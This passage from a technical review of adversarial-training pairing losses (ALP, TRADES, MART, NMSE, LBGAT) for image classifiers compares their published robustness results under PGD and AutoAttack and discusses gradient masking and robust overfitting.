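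The ablation doesn't show whether the gain came from the more even weights or from a stronger penalty. All the weights are below 1, so raising them to the power 0.4 also makes every one of them larger. In the example, the weight for the first two classes rises from 0.044 to 0.29. This strengthens the whole squared-error term unless $\alpha$ is reduced to compensate. A fair test would keep the term's average strength the same as with the original weights.

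Cui and colleagues also report state-of-the-art robustness on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards. In distillation on ImageNet, their changes raised the student's accuracy from 71.03% to 71.91%. The teacher is fixed in distillation, so ordinary KL training never uses the squared-error part of the gradient.

### The two losses in distillation

Kim and colleagues compared the two losses directly, but they did so by training student networks to copy a teacher on clean images. The students in the table learned only from the teacher's outputs, except those in the "no teacher" column, which learned from the labels.

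| Student and teacher | No teacher | KL, $T = 1$ | KL, $T = 20$ | KL, $T \to \infty$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-2, good teacher | 72.68% | 72.90% | 75.15% | 75.51% | 75.54% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-6, good teacher | 79.11% | 79.69% | 79.82% | 79.80% | 80.25% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-2, poor teacher | – | 51.36% | 49.69% | 49.46% | 49.20% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.28% | – | 77.52% | – | 75.84% |

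Kim and colleagues trained five students with a good teacher on CIFAR-100, and squared error gave the best or joint-best accuracy for all five. It beat KL divergence at a temperature of 1 by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Most of this advantage disappeared when KL divergence was used at a high temperature, as expected from the limit.

The order reversed with a poor teacher, and KL divergence did better than squared error. This teacher had trained for only ten epochs and classified 53.77% of its training images correctly, so matching its logits closely meant copying more of its mistakes. The best result, 52.07%, came from KL divergence at a temperature of 0.5. On ImageNet, training with squared error did worse than training without a teacher. Kim and colleagues suggest that matching logits may not suit large tasks, though they tested only one pair of networks on ImageNet.

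They found a similar pattern after corrupting some of the training labels. With fewer than half of the labels wrong, copying the teacher's logits still beat ordinary training. With more than half wrong, copying the logits no longer helped, and KL divergence at a temperature of 1 or below worked best.

In ALP and TRADES, the network's own clean prediction serves as the teacher. That prediction is poor early in training, and on a difficult dataset it is often still wrong at the end. The distillation results suggest that squared error on logits is riskier with such a teacher. This would fit the results for ALP trained with only clean images in its classification loss, which kept most of its accuracy on MNIST and almost none on Tiny ImageNet. But in distillation the teacher is fixed and the images aren't attacked, so the analogy can't settle which distance is better for a defence.

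### Why Kannan and colleagues preferred logits

Kannan and colleagues offered two possible reasons why ALP did better on MNIST than VAT with either direction of the KL divergence. The gradients of KL divergence can saturate, becoming too small to drive learning, and KL divergence does not change when all the logits for an image shift by the same amount.

As the gradients above show, both sides of the KL gradient are nearly zero when the clean and attacked predictions agree confidently, but then there is little left to correct. When they disagree, the gradient on the attacked side is $q - p$, which stays large. Saturation is therefore a poor explanation of why ALP beat the usual direction of KL divergence, especially if the VAT experiments kept the clean prediction fixed, as the original method does.

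When the KL divergence is reversed, the logits for the adversarial example can lose their gradient exactly when the attack succeeds with high confidence. Squared error avoids this because its gradient grows in proportion to the difference between the two sets of logits.

Saturation could also affect the training attack, since VAT searches for the change that maximises the KL divergence. The gradient of this divergence is tiny close to a confidently classified image. VAT rescales its gradient and PGD keeps only the sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless it is lost to rounding error. That is more likely on MNIST, where networks tend to be very confident, than on harder datasets.

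The second explanation is harder to believe. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the mean logit does not change the information in the probabilities, but suggest that it may affect how the network learns. However, a network can usually satisfy that part of the penalty without learning anything. In a typical classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the same final-layer features, plus a constant. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights, and the average constant from each class's constant, makes the mean logit zero for every image without changing any prediction.

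Kim and colleagues found that the logits of a teacher trained with cross-entropy summed to almost zero. If the same is true of the networks in ALP, the mean logit contributes very little to the pairing term.

Kim and colleagues' results also show how much matching the mean logit helps in distillation. Apart from a constant factor, squared error differs from the infinite-temperature loss only in that it also matches the mean. Matching it raised the five students' accuracy by 0.03 to 0.45 points. It had a clearer effect on calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For WRN-16-2, the average mismatch on the training images was 14.38% with the infinite-temperature loss and 10.46% with squared error. So the mean can affect learning, as Kannan and colleagues supposed, but there's no sign that it has a large effect on accuracy.

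The MNIST comparison may not show the effect of the distance measure, because VAT and ALP also attack different losses during training. Kannan and colleagues do not say how they handled the other details or how strong an attack they used to rank the methods. Mosbach and colleagues' stronger attack later erased one of ALP's small leads on MNIST, so even a small, consistent lead under a standard attack would not be convincing.

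### Squared error on probabilities

Wu and colleagues made a more recent comparison, using AutoAttack as the test. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, then replaced the KL divergence with a squared error in both the training attack and the pairing term. This replacement, called SCORE, comes from a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues. It measures the distance between probabilities, $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$, whereas ALP measures the distance between logits.

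| Pairing distance | Pairing weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3 | 83.62% | 46.92% |
| KL divergence | 6 | 81.45% | 48.04% |
| KL divergence | 9 | 79.42% | 48.53% |
| KL divergence | 12 | 77.91% | 48.20% |
| Squared error on probabilities | 4 | 83.94% | 49.04% |

Accuracies can be compared across the two distances, although pairing weights cannot. Squared error gave higher accuracy than the most robust KL network, by 4.5 points on clean images and 0.5 under attack. It was also 2.1 points more accurate under attack than the KL network in the first row, which has similar clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues report averages over three runs, and the standard deviations for these KL networks under AutoAttack are at most 0.33 points. The 2.1-point lead is therefore probably real, but the 0.5-point lead is less certain.

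This result is evidence against saturation as a general reason to avoid KL divergence, because squared error on probabilities saturates more. For clean logits $(20, 0, 0)$ and attacked logits $(0, 20, 0)$, its gradient is practically zero with respect to both sets of logits, even though the predictions disagree completely. If vanishing gradients were the main problem with pairing probabilities, squared error on probabilities should have done worse than KL divergence.

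Saturation may help, because a bounded penalty puts less weight on images that the network currently gets badly wrong, much as a low temperature limits the damage from a poor teacher. The squared error between two probability vectors cannot exceed 2, whereas the KL divergence for that pair is 20. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Some later defences combine the two distances. *D2R* (2025) uses KL divergence alongside a squared error, on the grounds that KL divergence is highly sensitive to small changes in probability. It is that sensitive when an attack makes a likely class look very unlikely, but not in general. In the earlier example, moving the first class's probability from above 0.99999999 to 0.9999 changed the KL divergence by only 0.00009.

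A direct test of ALP's distance would keep the TRADES attack, the clean loss and the network fixed, and replace only the KL pairing term with the squared distance between logits, with and without subtracting the mean. It would tune the pairing weight separately for each distance, since the same pair of outputs can have a squared distance of 8 and a KL divergence of 1.06. Neither Wu and colleagues' experiment nor the MNIST comparison in the ALP paper isolates the effect of the distance.

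## Pairing defences and plain adversarial training under the same tests

Published gains in robustness often combine the effect of a new loss with that of a larger network, a better training schedule or a well-chosen stopping point. The contribution of a pairing term is only what it adds to adversarial training that is otherwise the same. Few experiments isolate this contribution, and those that come closest show little gain from ALP and a modest gain from TRADES.

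### ImageNet without a pairing term

Kannan and colleagues' main evidence for pairing was that ALP reached 27.9% on ImageNet, while their own adversarial training reached 3.9%. Xie, Wu and colleagues then showed how weak that baseline was in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018, formally published in 2019). The paper proposes layers that filter noise out of a network's internal features, but its baselines are ordinary ResNets with plain adversarial training. The table compares these baselines with the networks from the ALP paper. All the attacks are targeted, with a limit of 16/255.

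| Network and training | Attack steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, M-PGD | 10 | 3.9% |
| InceptionV3, ALP | 10 | 27.9% |
| ResNet-101, ALP | 10 | 30.2% |
| ResNet-101, plain adversarial training | 10 | 49.7% |
| ResNet-152, plain adversarial training | 10 | 52.5% |
| ResNet-152, plain adversarial training | 2,000 | 39.2% |

Xie and colleagues compare their results with ALP's 27.9% but caution that the systems differ in network and code. ALP's own ResNet-101 is a closer match, and plain adversarial training beats it by 19.5 points. The tests still differed, as Kannan and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy over several attacks, whereas Xie and colleagues used PGD towards random classes, with slightly smaller steps in their ten-step version. But the ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy after 2,000 steps, when further steps barely helped the attacker. An attack of up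 to 1,000 steps had cut the released ALP network's accuracy to 0.6%, although that network was trained with a weaker recipe than the ALP paper's.

Several choices could explain the improvement over 3.9%. Xie and colleagues trained only on attacked images, whereas M-PGD mixes in clean ones. Their training attack took 30 steps of 1/255, starting from a random point in 80% of batches and from the clean image in the rest. They used batches of 4,096 images, 110 epochs and mild label smoothing. Training the ResNet-101 took about 38 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 processors, or about 200 processor-days, compared with 320 on an older chip for ALP. Xie and colleagues do not separate the effects of these choices. Their training attacks were targeted, as in ALP. Engstrom and colleagues had criticised that choice, but it does not by itself stop a network from resisting long targeted attacks.

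The plain networks lose more clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 classified 62.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.9% after normal training, while ALP's InceptionV3 kept 72%. Some of the difference in accuracy under attack may therefore reflect a different trade-off with clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues didn't train a network with a pairing term in their setup, which would have tested this directly. Their results do show that ImageNet robustness doesn't require pairing. A 24-point gain is poor evidence for the pairing term when another team could raise the baseline by more than 45 points without it.

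### Equal training on CIFAR-10

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) compares plain adversarial training, ALP and TRADES side by side, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues had not done in the TRADES paper. All three methods used the same network (WRN-34-10), ten-step training attack, batch size and 100-epoch schedule. The pairing weight was 0.5 for ALP and 6 for TRADES. In the table, the feature attack works on the network's internal features, and SPSA is the gradient-free attack, run for 80 iterations. The perturbation limit is 0.031.

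| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 52.38% | 51.23% | 65.67% |
| ALP | 87.18% | 52.29% | 50.13% | 49.55% | 50.54% | 65.14% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 55.09% | 53.58% | 65.32% |

ALP does slightly worse than plain adversarial training under every attack in the table, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. TRADES does better than plain adversarial training under the four white-box attacks, by 2.4 to 3.2 points. All three defences score about the same under SPSA, but SPSA is far weaker here than the white-box attacks, so its results are weak evidence of their true robustness. Its weakness is also reassuring, because a gradient-free attack that beat PGD would have suggested gradient masking.

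The choice of weights slightly favours TRADES. Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose a weight of 6 for this dataset and network, but Kannan and colleagues never tested CIFAR-10, so ALP's weight was taken from another setting. Each row also reports only a single network. Summers and Dinneen found ALP 3.1 points ahead of adversarial training under long PGD attacks, while Mosbach and colleagues found no gain with fully adversarial batches. These results don't show a reliable benefit from ALP on CIFAR-10.

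The three methods rank in the opposite order on clean images and under white-box attack, so their differences may partly reflect how much clean accuracy each gives up for robustness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' published TRADES results allow a rough check under the same 20-step test. Linear interpolation between their results for weights of 1 and 6 gives about 52.9% robust accuracy at the clean accuracy of the plain network above, and 52.1% at ALP's. The measured values for those two networks are 53.97% and 52.29%, respectively. The true TRADES curve probably lies above the line, because on ResNet-18 the first increases in the weight gained more robustness per point of clean accuracy lost than later ones did. Even so, much of TRADES's lead over the other two could come from giving up clean accuracy.

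PGD probably overstates the benefit of hypersphere embedding, the method that the comparison was meant to test. The method normalises the final-layer features and weights, so every logit is a cosine between −1 and 1. Adding it to TRADES raised accuracy under 500-step PGD from 54.84% to 60.75%, but accuracy under FAB went from 53.58% to 53.50%. FAB does not depend on the scale of the logits, so the apparent gain probably came from small logits weakening PGD's attack on cross-entropy.

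A related experiment suggests that it matters which versions of an image are paired. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with strong random distortions of the training images. They added a penalty on the difference between the predictions for two distorted copies of the same image, measured with a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 55.18% without the penalty. With the penalty, it fell to 53.20% when only one copy was attacked and to 53.11% when neither was, but rose to 56.38% when both were.

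Adding ALP's pairing of attacked and unattacked copies to adversarial training thus lowered the score by about two points. A plausible reason is that the penalty lets the clean output pull the network towards features that work well on clean images but not under attack. The experiment differs from ALP in its distance measure and its use of distorted copies, so it can support the ALP result but not confirm it.

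### Noise, blur and weather

Some researchers thought ALP might still be useful against ordinary image damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) acknowledges that attacks had bypassed ALP but reports that it made predictions markedly more stable under noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. On a Tiny ImageNet version of the test, a publicly available ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ALP changed its prediction 41% less often when the distortion changed slightly.

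That result does not separate the effect of pairing from that of the adversarial examples ALP also uses. The hypersphere experiments come closer, with a CIFAR-10 test that averages accuracy over many kinds of corruption. Plain adversarial training scored 77.23%, ALP 77.73% and TRADES 75.36%. ALP's lead over plain adversarial training and TRADES's deficit are both about the same as on clean images, so on this measure pairing seems to add nothing beyond its effect on clean accuracy. ALP could still help more with stability than with accuracy.

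### Early stopping and the TRADES lead

In the original results, TRADES beat Mądry and colleagues' network by 9.6 points, a much larger lead than in the equal-training comparison. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, traced most of that gap to when training stopped.

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise. In normal training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice and colleagues call the decline in adversarial training robust overfitting. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%.

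TRADES overfits too. Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end of a longer schedule and saw accuracy fall from 55.9% at the best point to 49.4%. The TRADES paper had compared its network, taken from an early point in training, with one trained to the end. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% under the attack from the TRADES paper, about a point above the published TRADES figure. Under Rice and colleagues' slightly stronger PGD attack, the plain network reached 56.8% and TRADES reached 55.0%.

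Rice and colleagues selected the best checkpoint using test images, which can inflate a result. The effect appears to be small, because a ResNet-18 selected with 1,000 held-out training images scored only 0.2 points less than the one selected on the test set. They also describe their network as a WRN-28-10, the same as for TRADES, but the TRADES paper names the deeper WRN-34-10. If anything, the extra depth should have favoured TRADES.

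The comparison changes again under AutoAttack. The next table combines Croce and Hein's results with network sizes and one further result collected in *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). The perturbation limit is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are practically the same.

| Training | Network | Clean | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
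| TRADES, original | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.08% |
| Plain, stopped early | WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 57.00% | 53.42% |
| TRADES, retuned | WRN-34-20 | 86.43% | – | 54.39% |

AutoAttack reduced the original TRADES network's robust accuracy to 53.08%, 3.35 points below the 56.43% that its inventors had measured with 1,000 steps of PGD. The drop is moderate, similar to the one for Mądry and colleagues' network, and nearly all of it comes from the targeted margin attack. Square Attack alone left TRADES with 59.43%, well above the white-box results, so this network shows no sign of gradient masking. ALP networks appear to have no published AutoAttack scores.

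The accuracy of early-stopped plain training fell by 3.6 points between APGD-CE and the full AutoAttack, compared with 2.2 for TRADES, so PGD on cross-entropy had overstated plain training's advantage. Plain training still leads by 0.34 points, but with a network that has twice the width and about four times the parameters. On networks of the same size, retuned TRADES leads by about one point and also has higher clean accuracy. Awais and colleagues copied these scores from other papers with different training settings, so the one-point difference could come from the tuning.

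The extra width may not explain much either. In Awais and colleagues' own plain adversarial training, WRN-34-10 scored 49.7% under PGD and WRN-34-20 scored 49.1%. A reasonable estimate is that the KL pairing term adds zero to three points on CIFAR-10, rather than the more than nine suggested by the original comparison.

### When TRADES masks its gradients

All these comparisons assume that a TRADES network is as robust as its PGD results imply, to within a few points. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this assumption is sometimes badly wrong. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a pairing weight of 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the random seed. The next table compares one normal run with one that went wrong.

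| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The masked network scores higher on clean images and under ten-step PGD, but its robust accuracy is about half that of the other network. Researchers commonly use PGD to choose among checkpoints or runs, which here would select the less robust network. Square Attack was also more effective than both white-box attacks in the table, a well-known sign of gradient masking.

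Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks with a learning rate of 0.1 for each of the following CIFAR-100 settings.

| Pairing weight | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

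Masking also depended on the learning rate. With a weight of 3 and a batch size of 128, it occurred in no runs at a rate of 0.01 and in all ten at 0.05. Most of these experiments kept the rate constant, which is unusual, but masking also occurred in all three runs with a weight of 1 and a rate lowered on a schedule. Those runs averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

Masking was less common on CIFAR-10. With a batch size of 256, it appeared in one of six runs at a weight of 1 and in none at 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, it appeared in two of three runs at a weight of 1, all three at 3 and none at 6. These samples are too small to rule out occasional failures. A method that fails in a third of runs would still have about a 9% chance of producing no failures in six.

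Under Zhang, Yu and colleagues' usual settings (a weight of 6, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1), one CIFAR-100 run in ten was masked. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should fully trust ordinary TRADES as a baseline for multi-class tasks without their fix. That seems too strong for CIFAR-10 at a weight of 6, especially where researchers report AutoAttack results. It is a fair warning for low weights, datasets with many classes and any study that relies on PGD alone.

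### How the masking shows during training

An evaluator can detect masking with Square Attack after training, but Li and colleagues wanted a cheaper signal that works during it. They used a measure of how far an attack is from having converged. For a clean image $x$, an attacked copy $x^k$ and the loss gradient $g$ at that copy, it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (x + \delta - x^k)^\top g = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - (x^k - x)^\top g .$$

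The measure estimates how much further the loss would rise if the attacker could move anywhere within the limit and the gradient stayed the same. Suppose there are two pixels, the limit is 8 and the gradient is $(0.3, -0.1)$. If the attack has changed the pixels by $(8, -8)$, both are at the best permitted values for the attacker and the measure is $3.2 - 3.2 = 0$. If it has changed them by $(8, 8)$, the second pixel has moved in the direction that lowers the loss, and the measure is $3.2 - 1.6 = 1.6$.

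In masked runs, this measure jumped within a single epoch, and the gradient signs at successive attack steps became less alike, as they would if the attack kept reversing direction. Accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed. Plots of the loss around individual images, using the same two directions as Engstrom and colleagues used for ALP, were rugged for the masked network and smooth for the normal one.

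Another sign was that the gap between accuracy on clean and attacked training images suddenly narrowed, and in some epochs the network classified the attacked copies more accurately than the clean ones. A similar reversal occurs in adversarial training with one-step attacks, where accuracy under the training attack can exceed clean accuracy while accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes that failure to the fixed step size, which lets a network reduce the loss at the distance where the attack lands without reducing it at other distances. TRADES uses ten steps, so this explanation may not apply, but in both cases the network seems to adapt to its training attack instead of becoming robust.

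Li and colleagues think the KL term is responsible. Since TRADES attaches no label to the attacked image, a network can lower that term by making differences between its outputs for the clean and attacked images hard for the attack to find. In one unstable run, the KL term's contribution to the parameter gradient spiked repeatedly during the epoch when masking began, while the clean loss's contribution stayed fairly steady.

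That is one run, and the spike could equally be a symptom of masking or its cause. It's also odd that masking becomes rarer as the weight on the suspected term increases. Perhaps the clean loss dominates when the weight is low, so training does little to smooth the network around each image and can remove the remaining penalty more easily by masking gradients. Li and colleagues' experiments do not test this explanation.

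### A comparison with ALP, and a cure

The released ALP network for ImageNet also had a bumpy loss surface and, like TRADES, was trained without a label loss on attacked images. Longer PGD attacks eventually defeated it. In Li and colleagues' masked TRADES run, however, accuracy was still 19.24% after 100 steps of APGD-CE, and gradient-free search found many more adversarial examples. Square Attack, which is also gradient-free, likewise did better than PGD against the squeezing network on MNIST.

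The failures also differ in how predictable they are. Both released ALP networks failed, whereas the same TRADES settings can produce either a sound network or one with masked gradients, depending on the random seed. A fair test therefore includes repeating the training, since a single good AutoAttack result does not show that the same settings will work again.

Some masked runs recovered on their own. In one, clean training accuracy dipped slightly and the convergence measure dropped to nearly zero in the same epoch, as if a difficult batch had pushed the network out of a bad region. Li and colleagues imitated this with the following procedure.

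1. After each epoch, compute the convergence measure on held-out images.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, reject that epoch's checkpoint.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, then continue as usual.

On the same seeds that had produced masked networks, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost matching the 20.1% of normal runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5% because masking no longer inflated it. These averages don't separate the effect of the noise from that of rejecting bad checkpoints, which might have been enough in runs where masking began late. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that smooths the loss with respect to the network's parameters, did not prevent masking. Raising the pairing weight or the batch size, or lowering the learning rate, is a simpler precaution but requires some tuning.

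### Loss, data and network size

Even where TRADES works as intended, other choices can affect robustness more than the loss does. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training reached a best robust accuracy of 53.3%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, raised this to 59.8%. Using a much larger Wide ResNet instead, without the extra images, raised it to about 57%.

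The 2020 AutoAttack results had a similar pattern. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's comparison used additional training data and scored 59.53%, about 6.5 points more than the original TRADES network. The next two, at 56.03% and 54.92%, used additional data or pre-training on another dataset.

A high place on a leaderboard such as RobustBench is therefore weak evidence for the loss used to train the model. Cui and colleagues' modified KL pairing loss was still competitive there in 2025, but in their own controlled comparison the modifications added only 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

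## Later changes to the pairing term

ALP and TRADES give every image the same pairing weight, compare two outputs of a single network, and let the training update change both. Later defences changed each of these choices, usually for a gain of one or two percentage points under AutoAttack. Other teams have retrained the two older defences, MART and LBGAT, while the figures for the newer ones come from the teams that proposed them. The perturbation limit is 8/255 or 0.031 unless stated otherwise, and "robust accuracy" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

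### More weight on misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, proposed MART, which gives the KL term more weight when the network does badly on the clean image. For a clean image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

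The first two terms are a label loss on the attacked image and a penalty for confidence in the most likely wrong class. The new weighting factor, $1 - p_y(x)$, is 0.064 for clean logits $(5, 2, 1)$ with the first class correct. If the clean probabilities are instead $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$, the factor is 0.8, more than twelve times as large.

MART's weighting makes the KL term pull the attacked output most strongly towards the clean prediction when that prediction is wrong. This is less of a problem for MART than it would be for TRADES, because MART also has a label loss on the attacked image. The weighting factor also shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so it rewards correct answers on clean images unless the update treats it as a constant. MART has no separate loss for clean images.

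*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) and *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later retrained MART alongside TRADES and plain adversarial training. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Test | Plain | TRADES | MART |
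|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.77% / 42.42% | 81.25% / 48.54% | 82.15% / 47.83% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.28% / 46.33% | 82.39% / 48.04% | 81.91% / 47.45% |
| Waseda and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 86.06% / 46.26% | 84.33% / 51.75% | 86.10% / 49.11% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 86.87% / 47.78% | 82.13% / 50.38% | 81.57% / 49.58% |
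| Waseda and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.82% / 19.50% | 54.74% / 23.60% | 54.54% / 26.04% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.48% / 23.85% | 56.71% / 23.91% | 55.26% / 24.13% |

MART's lead over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is 5.4 points in one paper and 1.1 in the other. Robust overfitting probably explains most of the difference. Liu and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. By the end of training, their network with plain adversarial training had fallen to 41.36%, close to the 42.42% in the first row.

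MART is less robust than TRADES in all four CIFAR-10 tests, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it is more robust with ResNet-18, but both papers found it less robust with wide networks. Its clearest advantage is on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where Waseda and colleagues measured 59.89% robust accuracy for MART and 53.98% for TRADES, with higher clean accuracy for MART as well. The weighting therefore helps on some datasets but is not a general improvement on TRADES.

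MART compares more favourably with TRADES under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the WRN-32-10 network, MART leads by 1.3 points under 20-step PGD but trails by 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

### Relative instead of absolute logits

Liu and colleagues also retrained ALP and tested it with AutoAttack, which the older comparisons of ALP lacked. They conclude that ALP makes networks more robust at a noticeable cost in clean accuracy. They suggest that clean and attacked images follow such different distributions that requiring equal logits is too strict. Their replacement, normalised mean squared error (NMSE), divides each logit vector by its length before comparing the two:

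$$\big(1 - p_{\text{clean}}\big) \left\| \frac{z}{\|z\|_2} - \frac{\tilde z}{\|\tilde z\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

Here $p_{\text{clean}}$ is presumably the probability of the correct class on the clean image, which would make the first factor the same as MART's. The squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two logit vectors. For $(5, 2, 1)$ and $(3, 4, 1)$ it is 0.28, and it stays at 0.28 if training halves both vectors, so a network can no longer reduce the penalty simply by shrinking its logits.

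The next table shows the results for ResNet-18. All three methods use a label loss on attacked images only.

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 84.28% | 50.29% | 46.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ALP | 79.74% | 52.37% | 46.13% |
| CIFAR-10, NMSE | 84.77% | 51.56% | 46.60% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 58.48% | 28.36% | 23.85% |
| CIFAR-100, ALP | 57.29% | 28.12% | 23.57% |
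| CIFAR-100, NMSE | 58.88% | 29.55% | 24.82% |

On CIFAR-10, ALP lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, and its 2.1-point gain under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack. ALP did better on SVHN, where it raised robust accuracy from 43.02% to 45.67%, and on CIFAR-10 with WRN-32-10, where it raised it from 47.78% to 49.68%. The second gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, because the plain WRN-32-10 had lower accuracy under PGD than the much smaller ResNet-18.

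NMSE recovers the clean accuracy that ALP loses, but it improves robust accuracy over plain adversarial training by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues never test normalisation without the $1 - p_{\text{clean}}$ factor, so either the normalisation or the factor could be responsible for these results. They state the pairing weight for NMSE (5) but not for ALP, and a smaller weight might have preserved some of ALP's clean accuracy.

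Normalisation also lets a network shrink the pairing term by adding the same large constant to every logit. Adding 100 in the example gives $(105, 102, 101)$ and $(103, 104, 101)$. Neither prediction changes, but the vectors now point in almost the same direction, and the squared distance between the normalised vectors falls from 0.28 to 0.00025. Cross-entropy doesn't prevent this because a shared constant doesn't change the softmax output, but subtracting each vector's mean before normalising would. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the problem, and it is unknown whether their networks exploited it.

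The full method adds parameter interpolation, which replaces the network's parameters after each epoch with a weighted average of the new values and the previous average. At epoch $n$ the previous average has weight $(n+1)/(n+10)$, which rises from 0.18 in the first epoch to 0.93 in the 120th. This slows the late changes that accompany robust overfitting. Every row of the next table uses interpolation, so the table compares the pairing terms more fairly. The network is WRN-32-10, and each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

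| Training with interpolation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.56% / 48.35% | 60.09% / 29.47% |
| ALP | 83.35% / 52.35% | 59.25% / 28.94% |
| TRADES | 82.08% / 53.73% | 59.78% / 29.25% |
| NMSE | 85.04% / 53.83% | 61.04% / 30.07% |

These are the best results for NMSE. On CIFAR-10, it matches TRADES under AutoAttack with three points more clean accuracy, and it beats ALP on both measures. The advantage in clean accuracy is less dependable on a smaller network. A ResNet-18 trained with NMSE and interpolation reached 48.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 80.96%, almost four points lower than without interpolation.

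### A separate guide model

In all these methods, the attacked output has to match the clean output of the same network. That network is usually less accurate on clean images than a normally trained one, so it makes a mediocre teacher. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (LBGAT), used a second network as the partner. With $g$ for the logits of the guide and $f$ for those of the network under defence, the basic loss is

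$$\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big) + \big\| g(x) - f(x') \big\|_2^2 .$$

The guide receives only clean images and learns from their labels, while the defended network receives only attacked images and learns the labels indirectly, by matching the guide's outputs. Both networks train at the same time, and the pairing term also moves the guide towards outputs that the defended network can reproduce under attack.

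Waseda and colleagues trained LBGAT five times in each setting. With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 88.19% clean and 52.56% robust accuracy, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was over ten points higher than that of TRADES (68.17% against 57.61%), and its robust accuracy was practically the same. On Imagenette, it did worse than plain adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, but they had to lower its learning rate there because the gradients exploded.

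*D2R*, which builds on LBGAT by combining squared error with KL divergence, reports similar LBGAT results on CIFAR-10, with 88.22% clean and 52.23% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it reports 60.64% and 29.33%, far from the 68.17% and 26.92% that Waseda and colleagues measured with the same type of network. The CIFAR-100 figures probably come from different versions or settings of LBGAT, so only the CIFAR-10 result is a close reproduction.

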